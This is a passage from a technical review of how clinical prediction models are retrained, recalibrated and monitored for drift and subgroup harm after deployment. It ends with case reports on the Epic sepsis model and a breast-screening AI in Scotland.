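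When the models identified 25 medical conditions in the South, the average AUC was 0.662 with plain retraining, 0.662 with EWC, 0.728 with replay, and 0.744 with a combination of EWC and modified replay. For deaths in hospital, the gap between plain retraining and the combination was much smaller, 0.848 against 0.864. Replay sometimes made predictions worse, as it did for death within the next 24 hours in the Northeast, where it scored 0.839 against 0.864 for plain retraining. A company therefore cannot assume that a remedy that worked for one prediction will work for another.

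The averages also don't show whether any loss was among the Boston patients or the new ones. Replay requires data from the earlier patients, which a hospital that bought its model from a company will rarely have. Even EWC needed some stored cases here to identify which weights were important.

A company that still holds all its training data can take the simpler option of training on all of it together, which removes the main cause of forgetting. *Domain-incremental white blood cell classification with privacy-aware continual learning* found severe forgetting when researchers updated a model on one dataset after another, and the highest accuracy when they trained on all the datasets together. Joint training does not guarantee good results at every site, as the Toronto study showed.

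Another approach is to reject unfamiliar data. *Robust by Design* (Daouk, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that classifies kidney images from patients with lupus, an autoimmune disease. The study used 9,674 images from Cologne, Stanford and Chicago. The system accepts a new image for retraining only if it resembles the existing training data and the model classifies it with high confidence. It then keeps the retrained model only if no performance measure has worsened by more than 5%.

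The entry test protects the old population, but it also means the system learns little about a new one, because patients who differ most from the training data are the most likely to fail the test. The experiment did not include a new hospital, since all the images came from the same collection. The system also labels each accepted image with the model's own prediction, so it may repeat the model's mistakes.

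The researchers tested five images, retraining the model on one at a time. All five updates passed, but sensitivity fell each time, from about 62.6% to between 59.9% and 61.1%. A single image among more than 8,000 is very unlikely to have caused these drops, so they probably reflect random variation in retraining. But an update that caused a real loss of the same size would also pass the 5% rule, and a series of such losses could amount to bio-creep.

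### Learning, potential and retention

When a company updates its model and its test data together, either update can change the score. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures to separate the two effects. All five researchers work at the FDA, but the measures are a research proposal, not a regulatory requirement.

Let Mₙ be the model after update n, and Dₙ the test set at that point. S(Mₙ | Dₙ) is the model's score on that test set, for example its AUC. Learning compares the new model with the previous one on the same new test set:

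learning = S(Mₙ | Dₙ) − S(Mₙ₋₁ | Dₙ)

Potential is how much worse the previous model does on the new test set than on the old one. It shows how much performance would have fallen if the company had changed nothing:

potential = S(Mₙ₋₁ | Dₙ₋₁) − S(Mₙ₋₁ | Dₙ)

Retention is the new model's weighted average score on all the earlier test sets:

retention = Σ wₖ · S(Mₙ | Dₖ), for k = 0 to n − 1

The weights wₖ add up to 1 and shrink exponentially with the age of the test set. In the paper, each test set counts about 61% as much as the next newer one.

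Subtracting potential from learning gives S(Mₙ | Dₙ) − S(Mₙ₋₁ | Dₙ₋₁), the change in performance that a company would ordinarily report. Suppose the old model scores 0.80 on the old test set and 0.70 on a new one, while the updated model scores 0.78 on the new set and 0.72 on the old. The company would report a small fall from 0.80 to 0.78. Learning is 0.08 and potential is 0.10, so the update recovered most of the performance lost on the new patients. Retention is 0.72, down from the old model's 0.80, so the updated model is clearly worse for patients like those in the old set.

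The researchers tried the measures on chest X-rays from an American image archive. They defined populations by source collection and type of X-ray equipment. At the start and at each of four updates, they used 1,050 patients for training, 150 for tuning and 300 for testing, half of them with the disease. They repeated each experiment 25 times.

In the first experiment, one population gradually replaced another. Potential was highest when the new population first appeared, and learning closely followed potential. Performance and retention stayed fairly stable, helped by the large overlap between successive datasets.

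They then repeated this experiment with all but the last layer of the model frozen after the initial training. Retention again stayed fairly stable, but learning never reached potential, so performance gradually fell. Freezing the layers protected the old knowledge but also kept the model from adapting to the new patients.

The last experiment moved through three populations more quickly. Performance was highest at the second update, when potential was lowest, so the high score came more from easier test patients than from a better model. At the third update, another population lowered performance even though learning and retention both rose. A reviewer who saw only the performance score would have preferred the second update to the third.

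A regulator could use the measures as prompts for further questions:

| Result | Possible meaning |
|---|---|
| High potential | The new test patients are harder for the previous model; a new population may have entered the data, perhaps unintentionally |
| Learning below potential | The update did not make up for the harder test set |
| Negative learning but better reported performance | The new model is worse than the old one, and an easier test set hides it |
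| Low retention | The model does badly on earlier populations, which matters if they are still among its patients |

The weights in retention are poorly suited to differences between hospitals. After four updates, the original test set has only about 10% of the weight, so a fall of 0.20 in its AUC would lower retention by 0.02. This is reasonable if the original data are out of date, but not if they came from a hospital that still uses the model. Burgon and colleagues allow for other weights, and a regulator could instead ask for the score on each earlier test set. The measures also don't cover hospitals that never supplied test patients. A company with one model and 300 test patients would also get much noisier results than those averaged over 25 repetitions.

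### Recalibration and local thresholds

Recalibration leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it cannot cause catastrophic forgetting. It is often enough when a model still ranks patients well. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* tested an existing model across regions and periods and found that its ability to rank patients (discrimination) held up while its calibration varied. Adjusting only the intercept, which moves all the predicted risks up or down together, consistently gave good results. Recalibration generally did no harm even where the model may not have needed it.

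Small hospitals may lack the data even to recalibrate a model. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days at one urban and two rural hospitals in Tennessee. According to statistical guidelines, the urban hospital needed about 14,000 patients to recalibrate the model and had about 42,000 a year. The rural hospitals needed about 16,500 and 15,300 but averaged 3,187 and 905 a year. Even at its higher 2024 volume of 1,584, the smaller rural hospital would need almost ten years to collect enough.

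Pooling all three hospitals' data provided enough records but hardly helped the rural hospitals. The urban hospital supplied between 88% and 97% of the records, so the pooled correction was almost the same as the urban hospital's own. Using only local data improved the rural hospitals' calibration on average but made the results less stable. The researchers also tried copying local records until they had enough, which worked at the larger rural hospital but not at the smaller one, probably because the correction overfitted to the few patients there.

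At the smaller hospital, the model also discriminated poorly, which recalibration could not fix. Its AUC there was 0.56, barely better than chance, compared with 0.63 at the urban hospital and 0.68 at the other rural one.

Brown and colleagues then used eICU, a large intensive-care dataset, to test whether artificial patient records could make up for the shortage. They measured how far each model's calibration intercept and slope were from their ideal values of 0 and 1. For the smallest hospitals in the South as a group, the distance was 0.77 with local data, 0.39 with the best artificial data, and 0.16 with pooled data. In the Northeast, the distance was smaller with local data than with pooled data in all three groups of smaller hospitals. So neither local nor pooled recalibration is a safe default, and artificial data did not remove the need to test both.

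It is also unclear how local a correction should be. *Against reflexive recalibration* notes that researchers disagree on what counts as a region, and that patients in London may differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris. The paper argues for finding the cause of miscalibration before correcting it. The earlier example of mismatched monitoring equipment also suggests doing so.

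Recalibration can do harm if nobody adjusts the decision threshold to match. *Multidimensional neuropsychological heterogeneity in obstructive sleep apnea* describes a model built with data from UK Biobank, a large British research database, and tested on 135 patients with sleep apnoea at a Chinese hospital. The model flagged anyone whose estimated risk of depressive symptoms was above 11.7%. It caught 84% of the patients with symptoms but also flagged half of those without.

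Two-thirds of the Chinese patients had symptoms, and the model's estimates were far too low for them. When the researchers recalibrated the intercept but kept the threshold at 11.7%, the model flagged all 135 patients, which made it useless to a doctor using the alarms. The update was still an improvement by the usual statistics, since the AUC stayed at 0.81 and the average squared error of the predicted risks roughly halved.

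Changing only the threshold can work well when the main problem is missed cases. *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (Yang, Soltan and Clifton, 2022), an early comparison, moved COVID-19 screening models between four groups of English hospitals. In Portsmouth, models from elsewhere detected an average of 67% of cases without changes, 79% with a locally chosen threshold, and 80% after fine-tuning. But a new threshold cannot improve how a model ranks patients. The average AUC in Portsmouth was 0.869 for the outside models, 0.889 after fine-tuning, and 0.902 for a model trained entirely on local data.

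### When a hospital should train its own model

Full local retraining avoids the mismatch between hospitals but discards whatever the outside data could have contributed. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, using records of about 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. They predicted kidney injury, circulatory failure and two blood test results. For each database, they compared a model trained only on outside data, the same model partly refitted to local patients, and a model trained only on local patients.

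The outside model worked best unchanged when there were very few local patients, because refitting it mostly added noise. Refitting was best with more local patients, until there were enough that the outside data no longer helped. For five of the six databases that mainly cover general adult intensive care, the outside data were equivalent to about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once there were about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients.

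Few hospitals could reach those numbers quickly. The Salzburg database contains 21,403 patients from 2013 to 2021, so a hospital of that size would need about four years to collect 10,000 patients and about 21 years to collect 50,000. By then, many of the early records would be out of date.

For most hospitals, then, partial refitting looks like the best choice. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) supports this with a model first trained on records from one Boston hospital. Without changes, the model's average AUC on outside datasets was only about 0.65. After fine-tuning on 30% of the local data, it beat models trained from scratch on all the local data, except on eICU. That exception fits the pattern, because eICU is by far the largest of the databases that Londschien and colleagues used.

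Some local patients are needed, but not many. In simulations, *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) found that a method for combining data from several sites beat simple pooling when the sites differed substantially and the new site supplied a small sample. Without that sample, the method gave no improvement. Londschien and colleagues got some benefit without local data by using a training method that penalises differences in average error between databases, but it usually reduced the prediction error by only 1% to 3%.

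Outside data are much less useful when the patients are very different. For a Chinese children's hospital, the records from the other databases, which consist mostly of adults, were only as useful as records from about 100 local patients for predicting the two blood test results. Such a hospital could do better with a few hundred of its own records than with hundreds of thousands from elsewhere.

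## Experiments on detecting drift and subgroup harm

In the retraining experiments, researchers scored each version of a model against known outcomes. A hospital that has just installed an update doesn't have those outcomes yet, so it has to judge the model from what it can measure in the meantime. Measurements that are available sooner tend to reveal less about harm.

### What a hospital can monitor, and when

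Inputs are available as soon as a patient arrives, so a monitor can compare this week's scans or blood tests with earlier ones and raise an alarm if they differ. It will miss concept shift, as well as harm from an update if the local patients stay the same. It will also raise alarms over some harmless changes.

Outputs are just as quick to collect. A hospital can track the share of patients who trigger an alarm, or how confident the model's predictions are, as Guan and colleagues suggest. Output monitors will usually react to an update whether the new version is better or worse, because its scores differ from the old version's. A policy brief by Cheuy, Na and colleagues describes a variation in which several other models check the output of a tool that detects bleeding in the brain. Disagreement identifies doubtful cases before a diagnosis is available, although models trained on similar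 patients may make the same mistakes.

Checking calibration requires outcomes, so a monitor for deaths within 30 days of surgery is always at least 30 days behind. But calibration can reveal errors that a ranking measure such as the AUC would miss. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, EuroSCORE's average predicted risk was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and the death rate had fallen to 2.8%.

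Measuring accuracy also requires the correct answers. A radiologist's report may supply them within a day, but a cancer that everyone missed may take years to appear. Some measures can change even when the model is working as before. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that accuracy and the F1 score, a common summary of missed cases and false alarms, both depend on how common the disease is.

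| Monitor | Earliest signal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Days, if enough patients arrive | Concept shift; harm from an update when the patients stay the same |
| Outputs | Days, if enough patients arrive | Changes that barely affect the model's scores; whether a new version is better or worse |
| Calibration | After outcomes arrive | Poor ranking; errors in different groups that cancel out |
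| Accuracy or AUC | After correct answers arrive | Losses in small groups; for the AUC, wrong risk levels |

### How a detector decides when to raise an alarm

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a common detector that factories have long used to notice small changes in a production line. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), a team from the FDA and two universities, applied it to medical images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*.

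They start with a reference sample of the images that the model is supposed to receive. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents a typical image. The researchers calculate how similar each reference image is to this average, which gives a mean similarity μ₀ and a standard deviation σ. In use, the detector calculates the same similarity for every new image and averages it over the day. If the average on day i is xᵢ, the sum that detects a fall in similarity is

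Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + μ₀ − xᵢ − k)

The allowance k, often σ/2, makes the sum drift back towards zero on ordinary days. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a threshold h, often 4σ. With these values, if similarity falls by σ and stays there, the sum grows by about σ/2 a day and crosses the threshold after eight or nine days. A matching sum detects a rise in similarity.

Raising h makes false alarms less frequent but delays real ones. The table gives standard values for k = σ/2, where σ is now the standard deviation of the daily averages. It also includes a simpler rule that raises an alarm whenever a single day's average is more than 3σ from the mean.

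| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a shift of σ/2 | Average delay after a shift of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 4σ | 168 days | 27 days | 8 days |
| CUSUM, h = 5σ | 465 days | 38 days | 10 days |
| One day beyond 3σ | 370 days | 155 days | 44 days |

CUSUM detects small, lasting shifts much faster because it adds up evidence that the simpler rule discards each night. The figures assume that daily averages are independent and normally distributed, which is rarely true of hospital data. For instance, weekend patients differ from weekday ones.

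False alarms create unnecessary work. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* says that a hospital should look for the root cause after each alarm, which can involve the developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians. A hospital that monitored 20 models with h = 4σ would get a false alarm about every eight days. Prathapan, a research fellow at the FDA, presented *AIM-CU*, a tool that takes the false-alarm rate a user will accept and calculates the settings and the likely delay in detecting a change.

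Zamzmi and colleagues tested their detector on a simulated hospital that received 100 CT images a day. On day 31, the share of images taken from the wrong angle rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. The 3σ rule raised one on day 34, but most later days stayed within its limits. When the researchers mixed children's chest X-rays into a stream of adult ones, CUSUM again reacted quickly, but had also raised false alarms before the change.

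These tests were fairly easy because the changes were sudden and there were plenty of images. The researchers stress that their method does not identify the cause of a shift. An alarm that coincides with the arrival of children's X-rays might still come from a difference in equipment or site.

### Inputs can shift while accuracy stays steady

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The images dated from 2016 to 2020, so they included the first wave of COVID-19. The model's 14 target findings did not include COVID-19.

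Their most sensitive detector combined a compressed version of each image with the model's 14 outputs. It measured the distance between an older and a newer set of X-rays, then repeatedly shuffled the two sets together to see how often chance alone produced a distance as large. It detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay, while the model's average AUC hardly changed.

The steady AUC may have been accurate, since a model can still recognise an enlarged heart during a pandemic. But averaging over 14 findings can hide losses. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, the average measures moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings moved more. The labels used as correct answers came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and a change in patients or in how doctors write could affect that software too.

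The detector was more sensitive to some groups of patients than to others. The researchers replaced a growing share of the newer set with patients from one group. Replacing 5% with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to raise an alarm, but it took 30% for patients over 65. The detector was also less sensitive with smaller samples. With 4,000 images in each set, it detected a shift toward men once 40% of the newer set had been replaced, but with 500 images it did not detect the shift even at 50%. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

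Kore and colleagues also explain how an unnoticed shift in the patient mix can make an accuracy check misleading. Suppose a hospital audits 90 men and 10 women each month, in line with its patient mix, and the model is wrong about 7 of the men and 2 of the women, an error rate of 9%. If the mix reverses to 90% women and the audit keeps its old quotas, the measured rate will still be 9%, but the true rate will be about 19%.

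How easy a shift is to detect can have little to do with how much it matters. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) studied 130,486 retinal images and a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Their best method trains a second model to distinguish reference images from recent ones. If it can do so on images it has not seen, that is evidence of a shift. With 500 images for training and 500 for testing, this method always detected a shift in image quality. For a shift in patients' sex, it needed 30,000 training images to detect the shift 79% of the time. Missing that shift would have done little harm, because the eye-disease model's sensitivity was 66% for both women and men.

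Sensitivity varied much more by ethnicity, from 50% for Native American patients to 79% for Indian patients, though the lower figure comes from only 261 test images. Shifts towards ethnic minorities were relatively easy to detect because their images were unusual in the reference data. The method needed more data to detect a shift towards Latin American patients, who already supplied about 70% of the images.

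### Finding the type of shift and correcting it automatically

An alarm is more useful if it indicates the right repair. For example, correcting for a change in disease frequency can make predictions worse if a new scanner caused the shift.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to tell these cases apart without diagnoses for the new patients. The method first tests the images and the model's outputs for a shift. If it finds one, it estimates the new frequency of the disease from the outputs and resamples the reference images to match. If the new images no longer differ from the reference images, it attributes the shift to disease frequency. If they still differ, something about the images has changed, and a further test on the outputs shows whether the frequency has changed too.

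The method needs both output monitoring and image-based tests because each misses some shifts. On chest X-rays, output monitoring detected fewer than 5% of shifts in patients' sex. On mammograms from 250 examinations, it detected 25% of scanner shifts, while almost all the image-based detectors found at least 80%. But image-based tests missed more than half of the shifts in disease frequency.

The researchers created shifts by resampling real X-rays, mammograms and retinal images. The method correctly identified 85% of changes in disease frequency with 500 new images and 95% with 1,000. It identified 85% of mixed shifts with 1,000 images. It cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population and has no category for concept shift, so a hospital would still need to investigate before choosing a repair.

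*ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) automates repair as well as detection. The system uses a large language model to test image classifiers and retrain any whose performance drops. Tzanis and Klontzas applied it to 18 models across five datasets, with a fall of more than 5% in any one measure triggering retraining. Eight models were retrained, which mostly brought performance back close to the original level. Before retraining, one of the eight, a COVID-19 model, correctly identified only 18% of one class of images in the new data, down from 92% in the original test.

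The study tested change over time on only one of its five datasets. In the other four, the "new" data were a random part of the same collection, so there was no real drift to find, yet six of the eight alarms came from those four. The trigger examined several measures for each class and ignored sample size, so chance could easily set it off. A hospital that used such a trigger could keep replacing a sound model because of random variation. The system also needed correct labels for all the new images, and the study did not check whether retraining caused catastrophic forgetting.

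### Should monitoring be a formal statistical test?

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals and companies should replace such rules of thumb with tests that have stated error rates. They would first test whether the data have changed, and then whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ chosen on clinical grounds. If M₀ is performance before deployment and M₁ is performance now, the second test compares

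H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  with  H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

The test raises an alarm only when the data would be unlikely under H₀, so its users can calculate in advance how often it will raise a false alarm and how likely it is to detect a fall of a given size. Dolin and colleagues prefer this to continuous learning, which needs frequent labels, makes model versions hard to trace, and can follow random fluctuations. Their position paper includes no experiment, so its case depends on how well the tests would work on hospital data.

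Delayed labels are a serious difficulty because the second test, unlike the first, requires outcomes. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, warn that until labels arrive, input monitoring may fail to distinguish a harmless shift from concept shift. Dolin and colleagues suggest using early substitutes for the final outcome, such as 30-day readmission in place of 90-day readmission, or choosing the most informative patients to label. Both save time, but the relationship between a substitute and the final outcome can itself change.

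Treatment can also distort the labels, as in the feedback loops described earlier. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that a CUSUM can still control false alarms if the records include the factors that determined which patients received treatment, or if the resulting bias stays constant over time. A new version of the model may well change that bias, because it changes which patients the staff treat.

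Repeated testing is easier to handle. If a hospital runs an independent test every week with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing ten subgroups every week would produce about 26 false alarms a year. A stated error rate is therefore of little use unless it covers the whole schedule of tests. CUSUM avoids part of this problem because its threshold allows for daily checks, and Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control false alarms across many monitors at once.

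Small subgroups are the hardest problem, for the same reason they are hard to test before approval. Suppose a subgroup has 20 ill patients and the hospital wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen below 90%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would sound an alarm if the model caught 15 or fewer of them. If sensitivity had fallen to 80%, the test would sound the alarm only 37% of the time. Dolin and colleagues propose searching for the subgroup with the largest fall, but they list this as an open problem. A search through many small groups will usually find one that looks bad by chance.

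The proposed test also starts from the assumption that the model is still good enough. The fewer patients a hospital has, the less likely the test is to reject that assumption when it is false, so a small hospital could easily take a failure to detect a problem as evidence that the model is safe. Formal tests are still better than an arbitrary 5% rule, and Dolin and colleagues are right to ask for stated error rates. But a hospital should report the power of each test alongside its result. After an update from another population, it would make more sense to require evidence that the model still works.

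### Fairness drift

Differences in a model's performance between groups can also change after the model enters use. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) call this "fairness drift" and measure it in 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and measured performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men.

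They also ran a second copy of each model and updated it whenever a detector found that calibration had worsened across the population as a whole. Every update was some form of recalibration that applied the same correction to everyone. The death model needed two updates, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six.

| Outcome, measure and groups | Gap without updates | Effect of updating |
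|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, accuracy, Black and White patients | Grew, as accuracy fell faster for Black patients | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Readmission, accuracy, women and men | Grew | Gap returned almost to its original size |
| Death, accuracy, women and men | Grew | Gap grew less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy, women and men | Grew | No clear effect |
| Pneumonia, calibration, women and men | Narrowed, as calibration worsened for men | Men's calibration improved more, which left a wider gap than without updates |

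Updating thus narrowed some gaps, left others unchanged and widened at least one. The last row shows why the gap is a poor trigger by itself. Without updates, the gap narrowed only because the model got worse for men, and the update widened it by reversing most of that decline. A hospital should check each group's performance before judging whether a change in the gap is good or bad.

Accuracy gaps can also mislead. The models were more accurate for women than for men from the start, probably because fewer women had complications and the models correctly classed more of them as low-risk. Yet in the initial test, sensitivity was lower for women by 14 percentage points in the readmission model and 18 in the pneumonia model. Tracking only accuracy would have made the models seem to serve women better.

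Women accounted for about 9% of the operations, so a correction fitted to all patients mostly reflected data from men. The urban hospital in Tennessee dominated the pooled recalibration in the same way. Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons. They only recalibrated the models, so the study cannot show how full retraining would affect the gaps.

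### A trigger rule with three responses

A hospital could combine these findings into a rule that matches the response to the strength of the evidence. The example assumes a model with 90% sensitivity and a minimum acceptable sensitivity of 85%. The rule would operate alongside the legal triggers, since a hospital's alarm does not by itself require the manufacturer to return to the regulator.

| Response | Trigger | Action |
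|---|---|---|
| Investigate | An input or output monitor crosses its threshold, or the hospital changes its equipment, coding or patient mix | Keep using the model; check the data feed, look for the cause and obtain correct answers for a sample of recent patients |
| Revalidate | The investigation finds a lasting change in patients or data; measured sensitivity is below 85% overall or in a named subgroup; or an update comes from a different population | Test the old and new versions on local patients, with separate results for each subgroup; require evidence that the model meets the minimum |
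| Withdraw | The whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is below 85%, or the hospital finds a dangerous fault that it cannot quickly correct | Restore an earlier version that meets the minimum, or stop using the model for the affected patients |

Suppose the model catches 48 of 60 ill patients in a subgroup. Its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a confidence interval from about 68% to 88%. The true value could still be above 85%, so the hospital should revalidate the model. If the model catches only 42 of the 60, the interval runs from about 58% to 80%, and the hospital should withdraw the model for that subgroup. With only 20 ill patients, even a serious loss of sensitivity may never meet the withdrawal condition. The hospital would then need to pool data with similar hospitals, or set a date after which it will stop relying on the model unless it has better evidence.

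The experiments support several parts of this rule. Kore and colleagues' results justify investigating after an input alarm rather than withdrawing the model at once, because inputs can shift without a measurable loss of accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues' work supports finding the cause before choosing a correction. Fairness drift is a good reason to measure each subgroup separately.

The 95% interval and the usual CUSUM settings are statistical conventions, and the 85% minimum is a clinical judgement. None of these experiments tested which trigger rules lead to less harm.

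The decision to withdraw a tool has the least evidence behind it. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* leaves unresolved when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to pause a tool. *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, the protocol for a study in Oman, describes one plan. A committee will review subgroups every six months, and the researchers will pause the model's outputs for any group with a meaningful disparity while they recalibrate it. The plan has not yet produced results. Whether a pause protects patients also depends on how well staff manage without the model. For example, switching off a model that catches 70% of cases in a subgroup helps those patients only if staff would catch more than 70% on their own.

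## Case reports from hospitals that run these models

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals were using. Cases like this show how staff discover that a model is failing and what they do next, which testing a model on old records cannot show. But several things usually change at once in a hospital, so the cause of the failure is often hard to identify.

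### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Epic Systems supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic developed the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation.

Researchers at Michigan tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019 and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The AUC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so it added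 little to what doctors already knew.

Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Much of the gap probably comes from how each side defined sepsis, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains. Epic counted cases billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about the definition. The fall to 0.63 therefore reflects both a stricter test and a new population, and the study cannot separate their effects.

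Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would also have missed more cases, and it was already missing two-thirds of them at a threshold of 6.

### Switching the alerts off

The pause in April 2020 came before these results, and for a different reason. Nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital's AI committee paused them three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. One of the committee's leaders co-wrote a letter about the case, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). It explains that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which makes this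 an example of concept shift.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the nurses' impression matched the number of alerts. They compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, while the number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations. If the missing patients had never triggered alerts, their absence would have raised the share to about 14%. The rest of the rise came from an increase in alerts from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share rose at most of the larger hospitals, while smaller hospitals varied more.

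Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because the patients who remained in hospital were sicker. Wong, Cao and colleagues counted the alerts but did not measure their accuracy, so the counts cannot confirm that they were "spurious", as Finlayson and colleagues call them. The pause was still reasonable, because even a correct alert takes up a nurse's time and the hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, not for a virus.

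### A version fitted to each hospital

The model's performance also differed widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC in external validations of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. A possible reason, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

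In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. The study set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

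| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One academic centre | One academic centre | Six academic and community hospitals | One hospital serving many poorer patients |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
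| Sepsis cases with no usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version beat it at every one. But no site ran the new version without fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from local data and how much from a better design. The sites also still differed after fine-tuning. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, possibly far fewer. The two academic centres still had the lowest AUCs, probably because more of their patients developed sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict.

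Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour because they are unreliable until a blood count is available, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis during that time. Counting these patients as missed lowers the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%, as the last row of the table shows.

Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. Staff trained it on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023, then ran it for almost six months in 2024, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 under a definition that Medicare uses to judge hospital quality, and 0.85 under one for public-health surveillance. On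 the same patients, the model would therefore meet a minimum AUC of 0.88 under the first two definitions but not the third. The researchers found no drift during the test.

The overall AUC also overstates the model's performance, because about two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

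Many hospitals have been slow to switch to the new version, which each customer has to fit to its own records. According to Wong, Currey and colleagues, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### A software upgrade in Scottish mammography machines

In the Scottish case, the AI failed without any change to the model or the patients. Researchers in Aberdeen tested Mia, a commercial AI that looks for breast cancer, on 55,916 past screening examinations from April 2016 to March 2019. The examinations came from NHS Grampian, the public health service in that part of Scotland. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. Its maker, Kheiron, had set a threshold of 0.1117, above which Mia advises calling the woman back for more tests.

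At that threshold, Mia flagged 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had called back 5.0%. Mia ranked the women very well, with an AUC of 0.95, so the problem was the threshold. The company had tested Mia on an older model of the same manufacturer's mammography machine, but not on the model used in Aberdeen.

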